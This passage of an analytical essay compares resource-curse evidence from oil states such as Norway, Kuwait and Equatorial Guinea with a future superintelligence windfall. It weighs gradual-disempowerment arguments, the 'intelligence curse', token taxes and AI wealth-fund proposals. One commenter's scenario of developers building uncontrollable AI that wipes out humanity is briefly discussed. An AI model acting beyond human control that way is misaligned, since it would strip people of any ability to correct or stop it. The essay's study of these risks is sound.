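Researchers can also compare places that share a constitution and national courts but differ in how much resource money they get. In a 2008 study, Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe compared the American states this way, using 73 years of data and case studies of Texas and Louisiana. States that depended more on oil, gas and minerals grew more slowly and had less competitive elections.

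Huey Long became governor of Louisiana in 1928 and used taxes on oil and gas to pay for roads, free schoolbooks and many jobs for his supporters. The legislature's lower house impeached him in 1929 after he proposed a new tax on refining, but the trial collapsed when enough senators promised to acquit him. He dominated the state until an assassin shot him in 1935. Louisianans got real benefits, but their legislature could barely restrain him. They could still vote, and he did not control Congress or the federal courts.

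Ross reviews seven studies of resource money or similar transfers within Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and the United States. In all of them, extra money helped incumbents stay in office, though one of the Brazilian studies found that incumbents' advantage lasted only one election. In Brazil, a 10 percent increase in federal transfers to a municipality was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that auditors found, and candidates for mayor became less educated. In the mineral regions of India, more politicians with criminal records won when mineral prices rose.

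Established institutions may limit the damage. *Deep Determinants of Corruption?* examines federal corruption convictions in all fifty American states from 1976 to 2012. More resource extraction led to more corruption where corruption was already common, but not in states that had been relatively clean. This is consistent with the weak form of the claim that order matters, although the study compares states rather than countries and looks at honest government rather than elections.

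Norway's municipalities offer another comparison because only some earn money from waterfalls, which parliament regulated long before the country found oil. A municipality with a large power station receives property tax, licence fees and cheap electricity from it, while one in flat country gets none of these. In a 2015 study, Lars-Erik Borge, Pernille Parmer and Ragnar Torvik predicted hydropower income from rainfall, terrain and the length of steep rivers, which local politicians can't alter, and measured how many services each of the country's roughly 430 municipalities produced for its money.

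Richer municipalities were less efficient, but a krone from hydropower reduced efficiency no more than a krone from other sources. The theory of the tax bargain predicts that hydropower money should do more harm, because people should watch how their own taxes are spent more closely. An experiment with 1,863 villagers in the Indonesian district of Blora, which Ross describes, did find this difference in monitoring. Villagers in the taxation group monitored officials more, while those in the windfall group did not.

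Hydropower income also seems to raise turnout in Norwegian local elections. Jørgen Juel Andersen, Jon Fiva and Gisle Natvik found this effect by comparing turnout at local and national elections in the same municipalities, because the income gives local politicians more to spend but has little bearing on who should govern the country. Norwegian voters apparently paid more attention when local politicians had more to spend, unlike the passive citizens described in much of the writing on rentier states.

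These designs are much stronger than comparisons between countries, but a mayor or governor cannot close the national courts or rewrite the constitution, however much money arrives. The studies show how windfalls affect competition and waste when somebody else protects the rules. They don't show what happens when the money goes to a national government, which usually protects those rules itself.

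### Explanations other than order

Norway was already an industrial country with high incomes in 1969, and rich democracies rarely collapse, with or without oil. Botswana shows that a democracy can survive a resource windfall without high income, but it is only one country. Sweden's history suggests that income and old institutions together were enough to keep Norway democratic.

The windfall per citizen also differs enormously between countries. Herb points out that $300 of rent per person and $30,000 will affect politics in different ways, not just to a different degree. Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates are divided between citizens on state salaries and foreigners in private firms, which he attributes to their very large rent per citizen. Governments there rarely naturalise foreigners because every new citizen would reduce the others' share. Norway and Trinidad and Tobago are also rich in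 oil but have no such divide. Their different politics may not be the only reason, since they earn somewhat less rent per citizen than the three Gulf states.

A diversified economy gives people incomes that the government does not control. *Why some countries are immune from the resource curse* (Aytaç, Mousseau and Örsün, 2014) develops this into a rival theory. In this theory, most people in some countries earn their living through contracts with strangers and want a state that enforces those contracts impartially, while people in other countries depend on patrons who compete for state money. Oil strengthens patrons where they already exist and has little effect elsewhere. In the paper's data on 150 countries from 1973 to 2000, resource dependence was associated with less democracy only in economies where people depend on patrons.

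They compare Norway with Russia, where the government's energy revenue rose almost tenfold in dollars between 2003 and 2008. The number of Russian officials grew by 22.7 percent from 2000 to 2010, while total employment grew by 4.7 percent. Order also matters in their theory, but markets, rather than parliaments, have to come before the money. The economies they class as contract-based are mostly in Western Europe, Scandinavia and North America, so the effect of contracts is difficult to separate from that of old democratic institutions. Economies can also diversify without any sharing of power. Herb argues that the Emirates diversified more than Kuwait because their ruling families profited from new businesses and real estate, while Kuwait's voters, who mostly lived on state salaries, had little to gain and could object through an assembly.

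State capacity is harder to separate from checks on power, because a competent civil service is itself a check when it can refuse improper orders. Norway had such a civil service before oil, while Botswana built one as the diamond money came in, with many foreign officials at first. But competence alone does not produce power-sharing. The Emirates run ports, airlines and public services well, yet voters cannot dismiss their rulers.

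Foreign protection may matter most in the smallest states. Britain kept Gulf rulers in place before oil, and an American-led coalition restored Kuwait's ruler in 1991. Norway has also relied on allies since joining NATO in 1949, but to defend an elected government against invasion. In the Gulf, allies have also protected rulers from their own subjects. When large crowds in Bahrain demanded an elected government in early 2011, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates sent more than a thousand soldiers and police to support the king. Two days later, his security forces cleared the protesters from the centre of the capital.

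## How is the comparison applied to superintelligence?

Oil gave some governments a large income that took few workers to produce. Several writers on AI expect superintelligence to do the same on a far larger scale, and they look to Norway and the Gulf for clues about who would benefit. Their argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence could produce most of a country's income with hardly any human labour.
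2. Whoever controlled it would then no longer need citizens as workers or taxpayers.
3. That controller could give the population plenty of wealth and still keep all the power.
4. Only checks already in force could compel the controller to share power.

Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates are good evidence that a ruler can share wealth and keep power, because their rulers have done both for decades. The Gulf states also give some support to the premise about workers and taxpayers, since their governments have managed without taxing incomes, but their rulers have always needed people to guard them and run the ministries. The oil states provide no evidence about whether AI will replace human labour.

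The history of oil also contradicts the premise that only checks established before a windfall can restrain whoever controls it. Kuwait established its National Assembly, and Venezuela a lasting democracy, well after they began exporting oil. Defenders of the premise must either weaken it to a claim about likelihood or explain why a controller of superintelligence would be harder to restrain than an emir.

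### How a state could stop needing its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that for over a century, about 60 percent of American output has gone to pay for labour. New machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines could not do. AI could compete with people at almost all mental work, which might leave them no other work to move to. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar point about the industrial revolution, when machines replaced muscle and workers could still take jobs that needed more thought. Carvalho treats mass replacement of workers as a possible disaster to prepare for, not a prediction.

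The effect on taxes is easy to calculate. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of the economy:

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, including AI, and ε measures how strongly taxable earnings shrink when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46 percent of the economy when capital receives 40 percent of income, but less than 10 percent when capital receives 90 percent. In the second case, the government would have to rely mainly on other taxes, such as taxes on AI companies or on consumption.

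States depend on their people for more than taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that they also need soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt, and officials and judges, who decide how to apply the law. They cite rentier states as existing governments that depend less on their citizens, and they expect AI to reduce that dependence further because it could do the work of the army and the ministries as well as bring in revenue. In 1938 Kuwait's ruler had his own income but still needed Bedouin fighters and armed villagers to defeat the elected council, whereas a ruler with automated forces would not need their help.

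Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people stay well off, and may even get richer, but lose their influence over the economy and the state. In the more extreme outcome, "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs in a country that looks wealthy. Qatar's citizens already live in something like relative disempowerment, while Equatorial Guinea is closer to absolute disempowerment.

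Carvalho explores the extreme outcome, reasoning from European history. European elites accepted wider voting rights and paid for welfare because they feared unrest and needed workers. If AI removed both reasons, elites would have no incentive to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. They could also avoid taxes easily without leaving home, whereas Kuwait's pearl merchants escaped a tax by sailing to Bahrain. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, its payroll and much of what it buys. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, it would buy and sell much less, and the government would have little to tax.

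An important difference from oil is that the state owns the oil in Norway and the Gulf and collects most of the rent, while private companies own the leading AI systems. A government would have to get the money from those companies. Carvalho expects a deal in which they pay more of the taxes and gain power over what the government finances. AI companies would take the merchants' place in the old tax bargain, and most citizens would be in the position of the indebted pearl divers, who got nothing from it.

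### What Drago and Laine take from oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use the oil comparison at length in The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labour would remove the first reason. Many parents would still want a human teacher for their children, for example, but those in power would gain nothing by funding schools.

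Drago and Laine expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them, but AI does not run out and will keep improving.

One proposed warning sign of a resource curse from superintelligence is a change in where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Under this proposal, the curse is taking hold when other countries' revenue begins to resemble that of these two. But Norwegians have kept both the wealth and the power, so a government's sources of income are not a reliable warning by themselves.

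Norway is their main example of a country that escaped the resource curse. They write that it did so "through excellent governance alone", having built a strong democracy and a capable bureaucracy before it discovered oil. They doubt that many countries could copy this, especially in a hurry, and note that few become good democracies to prepare for finding oil. Superintelligence differs in this respect because people who expect it can try to prepare for it, whereas Norway did not build its parliament to control oil money.

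Drago and Laine have little evidence that democracy protects a country if it is established before the windfall. Apart from Norway, they rely on Masi and Ricciuti's study, which included only two highly democratic countries. They also describe the study as covering what followed the discovery of oil, although its main test began when discoveries peaked.

Drago and Laine discuss the Gulf states using research by Eibl and Hertog, who found that rulers with oil build welfare states when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine do not count this as an escape from the curse, because the ruler still has an incentive to neglect people and can return to repression after the danger has passed. They also expect advanced AI to let a government spot nearly every threat, and cheap drones to make armed uprisings hopeless, so rulers would have less reason to offer welfare. They conclude that democracy is "likely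 a necessary precondition" for breaking the curse.

The Gulf's history supports only part of this. Saudi Arabia has cut benefits, and Kuwait has stripped people of their nationality. But no Gulf monarchy has dismantled its welfare state in the roughly seventy years since Kuwait began building one, even though the monarchies faced no serious threat of revolt for much of that time. A ruler may find it hard to remove benefits that people have come to expect, even if they cannot vote him out. But this protects them only if he cares about their anger, so the point about surveillance and drones is the most serious of the three.

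Drago and Laine also underestimate how much rentier states invest in people. They write that these states spend only what it takes to extract the oil and get it to the ports. Yet people in the newly resource-rich countries Smith studied got more schooling than he would have expected. Rulers who did not need educated taxpayers have often paid for schools anyway. This makes the milder outcome, in which people have wealth without power, at least as plausible as general poverty.

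### Agreements before anyone has won

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a reason to act early that does not depend on the comparison with oil states. The United States and China could agree now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might accept because neither can be sure of winning, but once one has won, it no longer has an incentive to share power.

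An example shows why even the country in the lead might agree to share power. Suppose one country has an 80 percent chance of winning everything and the other has a 20 percent chance. They can take the gamble, or agree to an 80–20 split whoever wins. Suppose also that the value of a share is its square root, so extra power matters less the more a country already has. For example, a quarter of the total is worth half as much as all of it.

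| | No agreement | 80–20 split |
|---|---|---|
| Leading country, before anyone wins | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Other country, before anyone wins | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Leading country, after it has won | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Both sides gain by signing the agreement before either has won, but the leader would lose by signing it after winning. This result depends on using a square root to value the outcomes. A government that cared about domination above everything else might prefer to gamble.

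The same reasoning applies inside a country. Almost all Americans might agree today that no single person or tiny group should be able to seize the government. But as it becomes clearer who stands to gain from AI, those people will do more to protect their position. Carvalho also wants governments to act "before we know where the chips will fall".

Kuwait is a partial exception. Iraq's claim to the country made the emir uncertain enough to accept an elected assembly when the oil money was already flowing. So democratic institutions can still be established after the money arrives, until a ruler is confident that nobody can remove him. Superintelligence could give a ruler much better grounds for that confidence than oil did.

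A deal of this kind divides power among those who might win. Most people and countries have no chance of winning, so they have little to offer in exchange for a share. In a discussion under the announcement of *The Intelligence Curse*, one of its authors warned that perfect coordination between the American and Chinese governments might leave two oligarchies ruling everyone else. Citizens of democracies currently have something to bargain with, because governments still need their votes, taxes and work.

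Signing a promise early also does not make it enforceable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concedes that making such commitments credible would be very hard, though AI might help to verify and enforce them.

### Are people in the oil monarchies poor?

Irwin and colleagues use oil states to argue for a token tax, a charge on the use of AI models based on how many tokens, or small units of text, they read and write. They name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries that earn most of their income from oil, and write that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty".

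This is defensible for Venezuela, where a 2021 survey led by Andrés Bello Catholic University in Caracas put about three-quarters of the population in extreme poverty. But it is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries, a group that starts at roughly $14,000 of national income per person a year.

An average can hide a lot of poverty, but Oman's child mortality in 2010 was less than a third of the Middle East average, which would be very hard to achieve if most families were destitute. Some Saudis are poor, and Philip Alston, then the United Nations' expert on extreme poverty, visited some of their neighbourhoods in the south-west in 2017. Many foreign workers in both countries are also poor, but poor citizens are far from a majority of citizens in either country.

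Drago and Laine list the same three countries, along with Norway, as rentier states. They use "abject poverty" for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the passage they quote from Eibl and Hertog uses it for Equatorial Guinea, which it contrasts with Oman. The Congo is also an odd choice because the $24 trillion of minerals that Drago and Laine cite there is untapped, so it brings no income to a ruler or anyone else.

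The mistake about Saudi Arabia and Oman weakens Irwin and colleagues' case. Many Gulf citizens live comfortably but still lack power, a separate problem that money has not solved. If they were destitute, a government could answer most of their complaint with money. Citizens of a country that taxed AI and paid everyone a generous income could also end up comfortable but without power.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. That would share the wealth, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could later repeal the taxes.

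### Does Norway show that institutions were the cause?

In a comment on *The Intelligence Curse*, Simon Lermen rejected Norway and the Congo as examples because the two countries differ in too many other ways. He argued that the textbook account leaves out important factors and does not prove that good institutions alone saved Norway.

One author replied by asking how Lermen explains the resource curse, and cited work by Terry Lynn Karl and Miguel Centeno on how a state develops when it does not have to tax its people. The author added that Karl's argument has nearly 5,000 citations. That count shows the argument is influential, but not necessarily correct. Both works concern what resource money does to a state, whereas Lermen had asked whether institutions explain Norway's success.

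Mehlum and colleagues give a better reply by comparing resource-rich countries. They argued against Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner, who had concluded that institutions played no role. But the result Mehlum and colleagues found is about growth, not who holds power.

Lermen is right about Norway. Norad lists democracy, offshore skills and an educated population among the conditions Norway had when it found oil, and Sweden's history suggests that Norway would have remained a democracy with or without the oil. The word "alone" in Drago and Laine's account is therefore wrong. This evidence weakens the premise about checks less, because that premise rests more on comparisons across many countries, which give some support to the weak form of the order claim.

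Lermen also doubted that anyone would stay in control. If AI can do every job, he argued, it can also do the work of companies that could make military, chemical or biological weapons. He expected developers to build systems they do not understand and cannot control, which would get rid of humanity. The comparison with oil does not cover this danger, because an oilfield has no aims of its own.

The author answered that they expect AI to keep improving after it has taken people's jobs. If it kills everyone, they argued, nobody will be left to receive the wealth, but people should also prepare for futures in which somebody remains in control. That is reasonable, though it means the comparison with Norway and the Gulf states covers only some possible futures.

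Another commenter thought a coup, propaganda or lobbying would disempower people long before their loss of economic importance did. The author replied that coups and lobbying become easier as people's work matters less, and that slow pressures can have sudden effects in a crisis, as when the world wars quickly reshaped industrial states. Kuwait fits both views, because oil had freed its rulers from needing taxes decades before the emir closed the assembly in a single day in 2024.

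### Would a secure ruler be generous?

Some people accept that one person might control superintelligence and think the result could be good. Seth Herd defended this view in a 2026 written debate with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. Both would prefer that nobody built such AI, or that it followed good values instead of one person's orders. They disagreed about whether a single controller or powerful AI in many hands would be worse if those options failed.

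Herd argues that rulers have mostly caused suffering out of greed, fear of rivals and ignorance. Russian nobles exploited their serfs for income, and some of the worst famines under dictators came from incompetence and false reports. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, more wealth than he could use and an honest adviser. Herd thinks most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, so this ruler would probably make everyone rich, since it would cost him almost nothing. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent, but he admits that his guesses are unreliable and that a sadistic ruler would be a catastrophe.

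He considers wide distribution riskier because advanced AI could invent new weapons or build still more capable AI. If almost everyone had it, a single vicious person might cause a disaster. Preventing that could require watching everybody, which would again concentrate power in whoever did the watching.

In reply, cousin_it argues that rulers have usually treated people worse when the gap in power was wider. King Leopold II was good to Belgians while his regime brutalised the Congolese. Rulers can also harm people whose labour they do not need, as the early United States did when it took Native Americans' land. Even a well-meaning ruler might impose a religion or an ideology, and he would probably choose an AI that agreed with him. If several rulers competed, those who spent least on ordinary people would tend to win. If many people had weapons, cousin_it expects that defences would improve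 along with the weapons.

The history of oil states provides some evidence against Herd's view. Oman's rulers became generous when they faced a rebellion, while Obiang faced no such threat in Equatorial Guinea and shared little. The Gulf handouts of 2011 came during a wave of protests. In these cases rulers gave more when they felt less secure. Herd could answer that Obiang, who took power in a coup, has never been safe from one himself, and that sharing oil money costs a ruler something, while superintelligence might make sharing nearly free. But that answer would mean that nothing in the past can support an estimate as high as 90 percent.

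Suppose Herd is right anyway, and everyone has a good home, excellent medicine and an income that today's rich would envy. They still depend on the ruler, because they cannot stop him from changing his mind or choose his successor. If they disagree with him about how people should live, he decides. His generosity therefore resolves the complaint about wealth but not the one about power. Philosophers often illustrate this with a slave who has a kind master. The slave may live well, but only for as long as the master wishes.

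Herd expects a secure ruler to allow free speech and to learn from criticism. That would make life under him much better, but he could still ignore his critics, as Gulf rulers can ignore their advisory councils. Herd also doubts that voters have much say even in democracies. Norwegian voters have had some, since the decision to curb Statoil depended on the 1981 election.

Herd's argument about weapons is harder to dismiss. A person could agree that a kind dictator leaves everyone else powerless and still prefer the dictator to a war fought with weapons that nobody can defend against. But there are other possibilities besides one ruler and AI for everybody. Norway put its oil under public bodies that answer to elected politicians, rather than giving each citizen a well or leaving the oil to one family. Herd himself thinks that a small group under democratic direction would be much better than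 a single ruler.

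## Would checks set up beforehand survive a superintelligence windfall?

Public control of superintelligence would protect people only if the public bodies in charge kept their authority once the money arrived. Norway's public institutions kept theirs when oil money arrived. A windfall from superintelligence could be much larger and arrive faster, and private companies would own its source. It could also last indefinitely and leave the state with little need for its citizens. Any of these differences might cause checks that worked for oil to fail.

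### A far larger windfall

In the model by Mehlum and colleagues, λ* = R/(R + Nπ(N)) is the lowest quality of institutions that keeps entrepreneurs from turning to grabbing. The table holds total profit from production, Nπ(N), at 80 and raises the rent, R. The last column is 1/λ*. If a grabber can get more than this many dollars of rent for each dollar of rent a producer gets, people start to abandon production.

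| Rent (R) | λ* | Most a grabber can get per producer's dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | $5.00 |
| 80 | 0.5 | $2.00 |
| 720 | 0.9 | $1.11 |
| 7,920 | 0.99 | $1.01 |

With a rent of 7,920, 99 times the profit from production, institutions have to be nearly perfect to keep entrepreneurs producing. An entrepreneur who could get even 2 percent more of the rent by grabbing would earn more by closing the business.

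These figures come from using the model well beyond its purpose. It describes entrepreneurs in countries that export resources, not rulers or voters, and λ does not measure whether a parliament can survive. The firms in the model also employ people for wages, so if AI did all the work, there might be no ordinary production left for entrepreneurs to abandon. We also cannot compare 0.99 with Norway's score of 0.96 for institutional quality, because that score is an average of expert ratings, not an estimate of λ. The calculation supports only the modest conclusion that institutions good enough for oil may not be good enough for a much larger rent.

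The best reply is that AI would enlarge the rest of the economy too. AI could make a bakery or a hospital more productive, whereas an oilfield does little for either. If profits from production rose to 720 along with the rent, λ* would fall back to 0.5. Competition could also keep the rent small, because companies that sell similar AI systems have to cut their prices, which gives customers most of the gain. The reply is fairly convincing as long as several companies compete, but it fails if one company or government has the only superintelligence.

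### Taxpayers, officials and soldiers

Norway's government still needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers after it found oil, so politicians who wanted to keep the oil money for themselves would have needed help from many of the people they were robbing. A government with superintelligence might need hardly anyone's help to do the same.

The best reply comes from *Controlling the capital after AGI*, which Trammell and Ho (2026) wrote for the research group Epoch AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do people's jobs.) They note that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, such as disabled people and especially the elderly. If a rich person cheats on his taxes today, other people's taxes fund the courts that pursue him, and those people keep paying partly because they would be pursued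 too if they stopped. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop such cooperation from supporting people who do no work.

They also give the opposing argument, close to Carvalho's, that democracy may not outlast the conditions that helped industrial workers organise and strike for the vote.

Pensioners are a less reassuring example than they seem, because they vote in large numbers and today's workers expect to retire one day. Gulf citizens are a closer match, and their case suggests that transfers can continue for decades while recipients have no power.

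### Less time to learn

Norway made the first deposit in its fund 27 years after the discovery of Ekofisk in 1969, and adopted the fiscal rule five years later. Before that first deposit, it borrowed too much, let Statoil grow too powerful and went through a banking crisis, but voters could respond at six general elections. If AI changed an economy as much in three years, voters might have only one election at which to respond.

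The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) estimates that large American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and cites a projection of over $1 trillion worldwide for 2026. These sums are investment rather than windfall income. Like Norway in the 1970s, the companies are spending heavily because they expect income later.

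One reply is that Norway could legislate quickly, passing its first law on the seabed within weeks, but needed decades to learn. Nobody in Norway had a plan for an oil fund when drillers found Ekofisk, whereas American politicians and AI companies are already debating AI funds. They can copy what Norway learned about saving and spending. They may not be able to copy what they will need to know about AI, because no country has yet made and corrected the relevant mistakes.

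### Private owners

Norway could license oil companies on its own terms because the state already owned the continental shelf. A government that wants part of the rent from AI has to take it from private companies, which, unlike an oilfield, can at least partly move elsewhere.

Norway's waterfalls are a better precedent than its oil, because they were privately owned when parliament imposed licences and reversion to the state. A government could similarly attach conditions to the permits, land and power that new data centres need. Doing so before companies build would be much easier than taking half of an existing company.

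Private ownership could also protect people from their own government. In the Gulf states, ruling families control the oil through the state. A president who wanted to use superintelligence against political opponents would find it harder if independent companies owned the systems and could refuse to help. But companies powerful enough to do that may also be able to defy an elected parliament.

### A windfall that need not run out

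Countries have tended to become more democratic after their oil production peaked. AI does not run out as oil does, so a ruler who used it to escape all checks might never face the shortage of money that has weakened rulers elsewhere.

An AI company's rent may not last even if the technology does. Chips wear out, and a leading model earns less once a competitor sells something as good. This mostly limits companies, though. A government that had automated its police and army would keep that advantage even if AI became almost free.

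A lasting windfall also helps a country that starts with good institutions. Norway has to save because its oil will run out, and many of its arguments about the fund concern future generations. A country with a permanent income would have less need to save. A lasting windfall therefore makes the starting institutions matter more, whether they are good or bad, and this difference supports the order claim more than any of the others.

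### What is in place in late 2026

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the United States is the obvious country to compare with Norway.

| Norway and oil | United States and AI |
|---|---|
| Public claim on the rent: state ownership of the shelf, a 78 percent tax and direct shares in fields | Ordinary taxes, with no special claim on AI profits |
| Independent regulator, separate from the ministry and the state oil company | None for AI |
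| Separate fund for the revenue | None |
| Rule on how much to spend each year | None |
| Parliamentary control of withdrawals | Congress controls taxes and spending in general |

Norway also lacked some of these checks at the start, and created its regulator, fund and spending rule after it found oil. The United States is closer to Norway in 1962, with old general institutions but no public claim on the rent. The missing claim matters most, because a fund and a spending rule are useless without public revenue.

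The White House has considerable power over the companies. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of its GPT 5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners. The government also held up some of Anthropic's Claude models with export controls, which it lifted after negotiations. Such interventions, which the president's staff decide on case by case, can restrain a company but not the president. An independent regulator with published rules could restrain the president at least a little.

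Other governments also invest in AI companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to support domestic start-ups and reduce its dependence on foreign AI. The fund is small-scale industrial policy, not a way to share a windfall. China's government has invested in AI companies for over a decade, often in return for a say in their decisions. Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, so the state's influence gives them no power over the companies.

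### Cash, services, shares or a fund

Trammell and Ho sort proposals for sharing the gains by how much control each gives people over capital, meaning the companies and machines that would produce most of the income. They leave aside how the government would raise the money.

Of the main proposals, cash payments (universal basic income) and free services give people the least control. Citizens keep their votes, and the politicians they elect can tax and regulate companies, but nobody gains any new power. A sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund like Norway's, also lets the state vote as a shareholder and collect dividends, even from a company that has moved abroad and no longer pays much tax at home. If the government gives shares directly to citizens, they can vote and collect dividends themselves.

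Trammell and Ho acknowledge that giving people shares does not always give them more influence. Someone with one of 340 million equal holdings can do very little alone, while a public fund that votes all those shares together could block a merger or replace a board. But citizens would control the fund only to the extent that they control the government that runs it.

The state might have reasons to hand out shares even if people could buy them with cash. Trammell and Ho suggest that people might save too little because they are used to relying on wages or trusting the state. They might also not consider how ownership affects others. If wealth could buy armies of self-replicating drones, a few very rich owners would endanger everybody, so each person who kept some shares would help protect the rest. Large investors can also buy into private companies that small ones cannot.

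Limits on selling would probably be necessary. Starting in 1992, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, and many people who needed money sold theirs cheaply. A small number of people soon owned much of the country's industry.

### OpenAI's fund and the 5 percent stake

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI produces. In the proposal, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI wrote that policymakers and AI companies should decide together "how to best seed the fund". The fund could invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, then pay the returns directly to citizens. The proposal did not specify the fund's size or who would control it. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence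 Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

Futurism objects that this would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry, and that the government could expand unemployment insurance instead. A widely invested fund like Norway's would reduce that risk. A more serious problem is that citizens would get payments but no stated power over the companies or the fund.

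By July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Under the plan that NBC Palm Springs describes, other leading AI companies would do the same, and a fund modelled on Alaska's would hold the shares and pay dividends. A March funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so its 5 percent would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5 percent of that every year, each person would get about $6. OpenAI's value would have to grow roughly 160-fold for its shares to pay everyone $1,000 a year.

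President Donald Trump has supported the general idea, saying that "the American public essentially becomes a partner" (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). But a small shareholder has little say in how a company is run, and Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the problem of regulatory conflicts. A government that owns part of OpenAI loses money when it delays one of OpenAI's models. Norway assigned oil regulation and ownership of its state oil company to separate bodies in 1972 for much the same reason.

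### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a far larger plan on 18 June 2026. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales would pay a one-time tax of half their shares. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations, so that the public received shares only in those. According to the sponsor's summary, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5 percent a year. That is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per American.

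The payment is doubtful in the early years. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable. If the shares paid dividends of 1 percent, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per person. The fund would also hold shares in a single industry, unlike Norway's, which spreads its money over thousands of companies.

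The bill would also share power, at least indirectly. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought would harm workers or the public. The president would nominate the members from a list Congress provided, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Sanders told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no". American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the bill, notes that the bill would override company bylaws on issuing new shares, so existing shareholders could not vote to prevent the transfer.

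People might compete to control the commission, since whoever controlled it would have great influence over every large AI company in the country. That would make the presidency more valuable to win and give a president more reason to fill the commission with loyal supporters. The limit on party members and the list from Congress would help, but much would depend on whether the president could dismiss commissioners at will.

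The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or shareholders might challenge the transfer in court. But Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, although Sanders could introduce it again.

| Proposal | Does it share wealth? | Does it share power? | Who could end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash or services | Yes | No new power | Congress, through a new law or budget |
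| Shares for every citizen | Yes | Some, if the shares carry votes | Congress, though courts may protect the shares as property |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Yes | None stated | Congress, if it had created the fund |
| 5 percent stake | A little at first | Very little | Congress, and perhaps the president under the terms of the deal |
| Sanders bill | Yes, if companies pay dividends | Yes, through the commission | Congress |

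Ordinary repeal would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. That is an obstacle for a single politician, but not for a party that holds Congress and the presidency.

### OpenAI's profit cap

Since governments have done little so far, the companies' own rules matter more. OpenAI once had a rule that worked rather like a tax on resource rent. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a company in 2019 to raise the billions of dollars it needed for computing and to offer employees a financial stake. The non-profit controlled the company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI reasoned that advanced AI might create far more wealth than any ordinary business, and that most of it should then go to the world at large.

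OpenAI removed the cap when it reorganised in October 2025. Investors and employees now hold ordinary shares, and the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company. It will get more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Chief executive Sam Altman had argued in May 2025 that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many strong companies. OpenAI also had a financial reason to reorganise, because the Japanese investor SoftBank had made part of a very large investment conditional on it.

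As a simplified example of what the non-profit gave up, suppose investors put in $10 billion under the cap and could therefore receive at most $1 trillion.

| Total value to divide | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with 26 percent of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

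The non-profit does better with shares unless the company becomes worth more than about $1.35 trillion, in which case it does much worse. (The example leaves out the extra shares and the lower caps for later investors.) So the change was reasonable for a charity that expected OpenAI to be an ordinary success, but it removed most of the protection in the case OpenAI had designed the cap for.

OpenAI had also planned to end the non-profit's control of the company. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there. The foundation still appoints the company's directors. Outside officials with legal authority therefore preserved one of the two checks but allowed OpenAI to remove the other.

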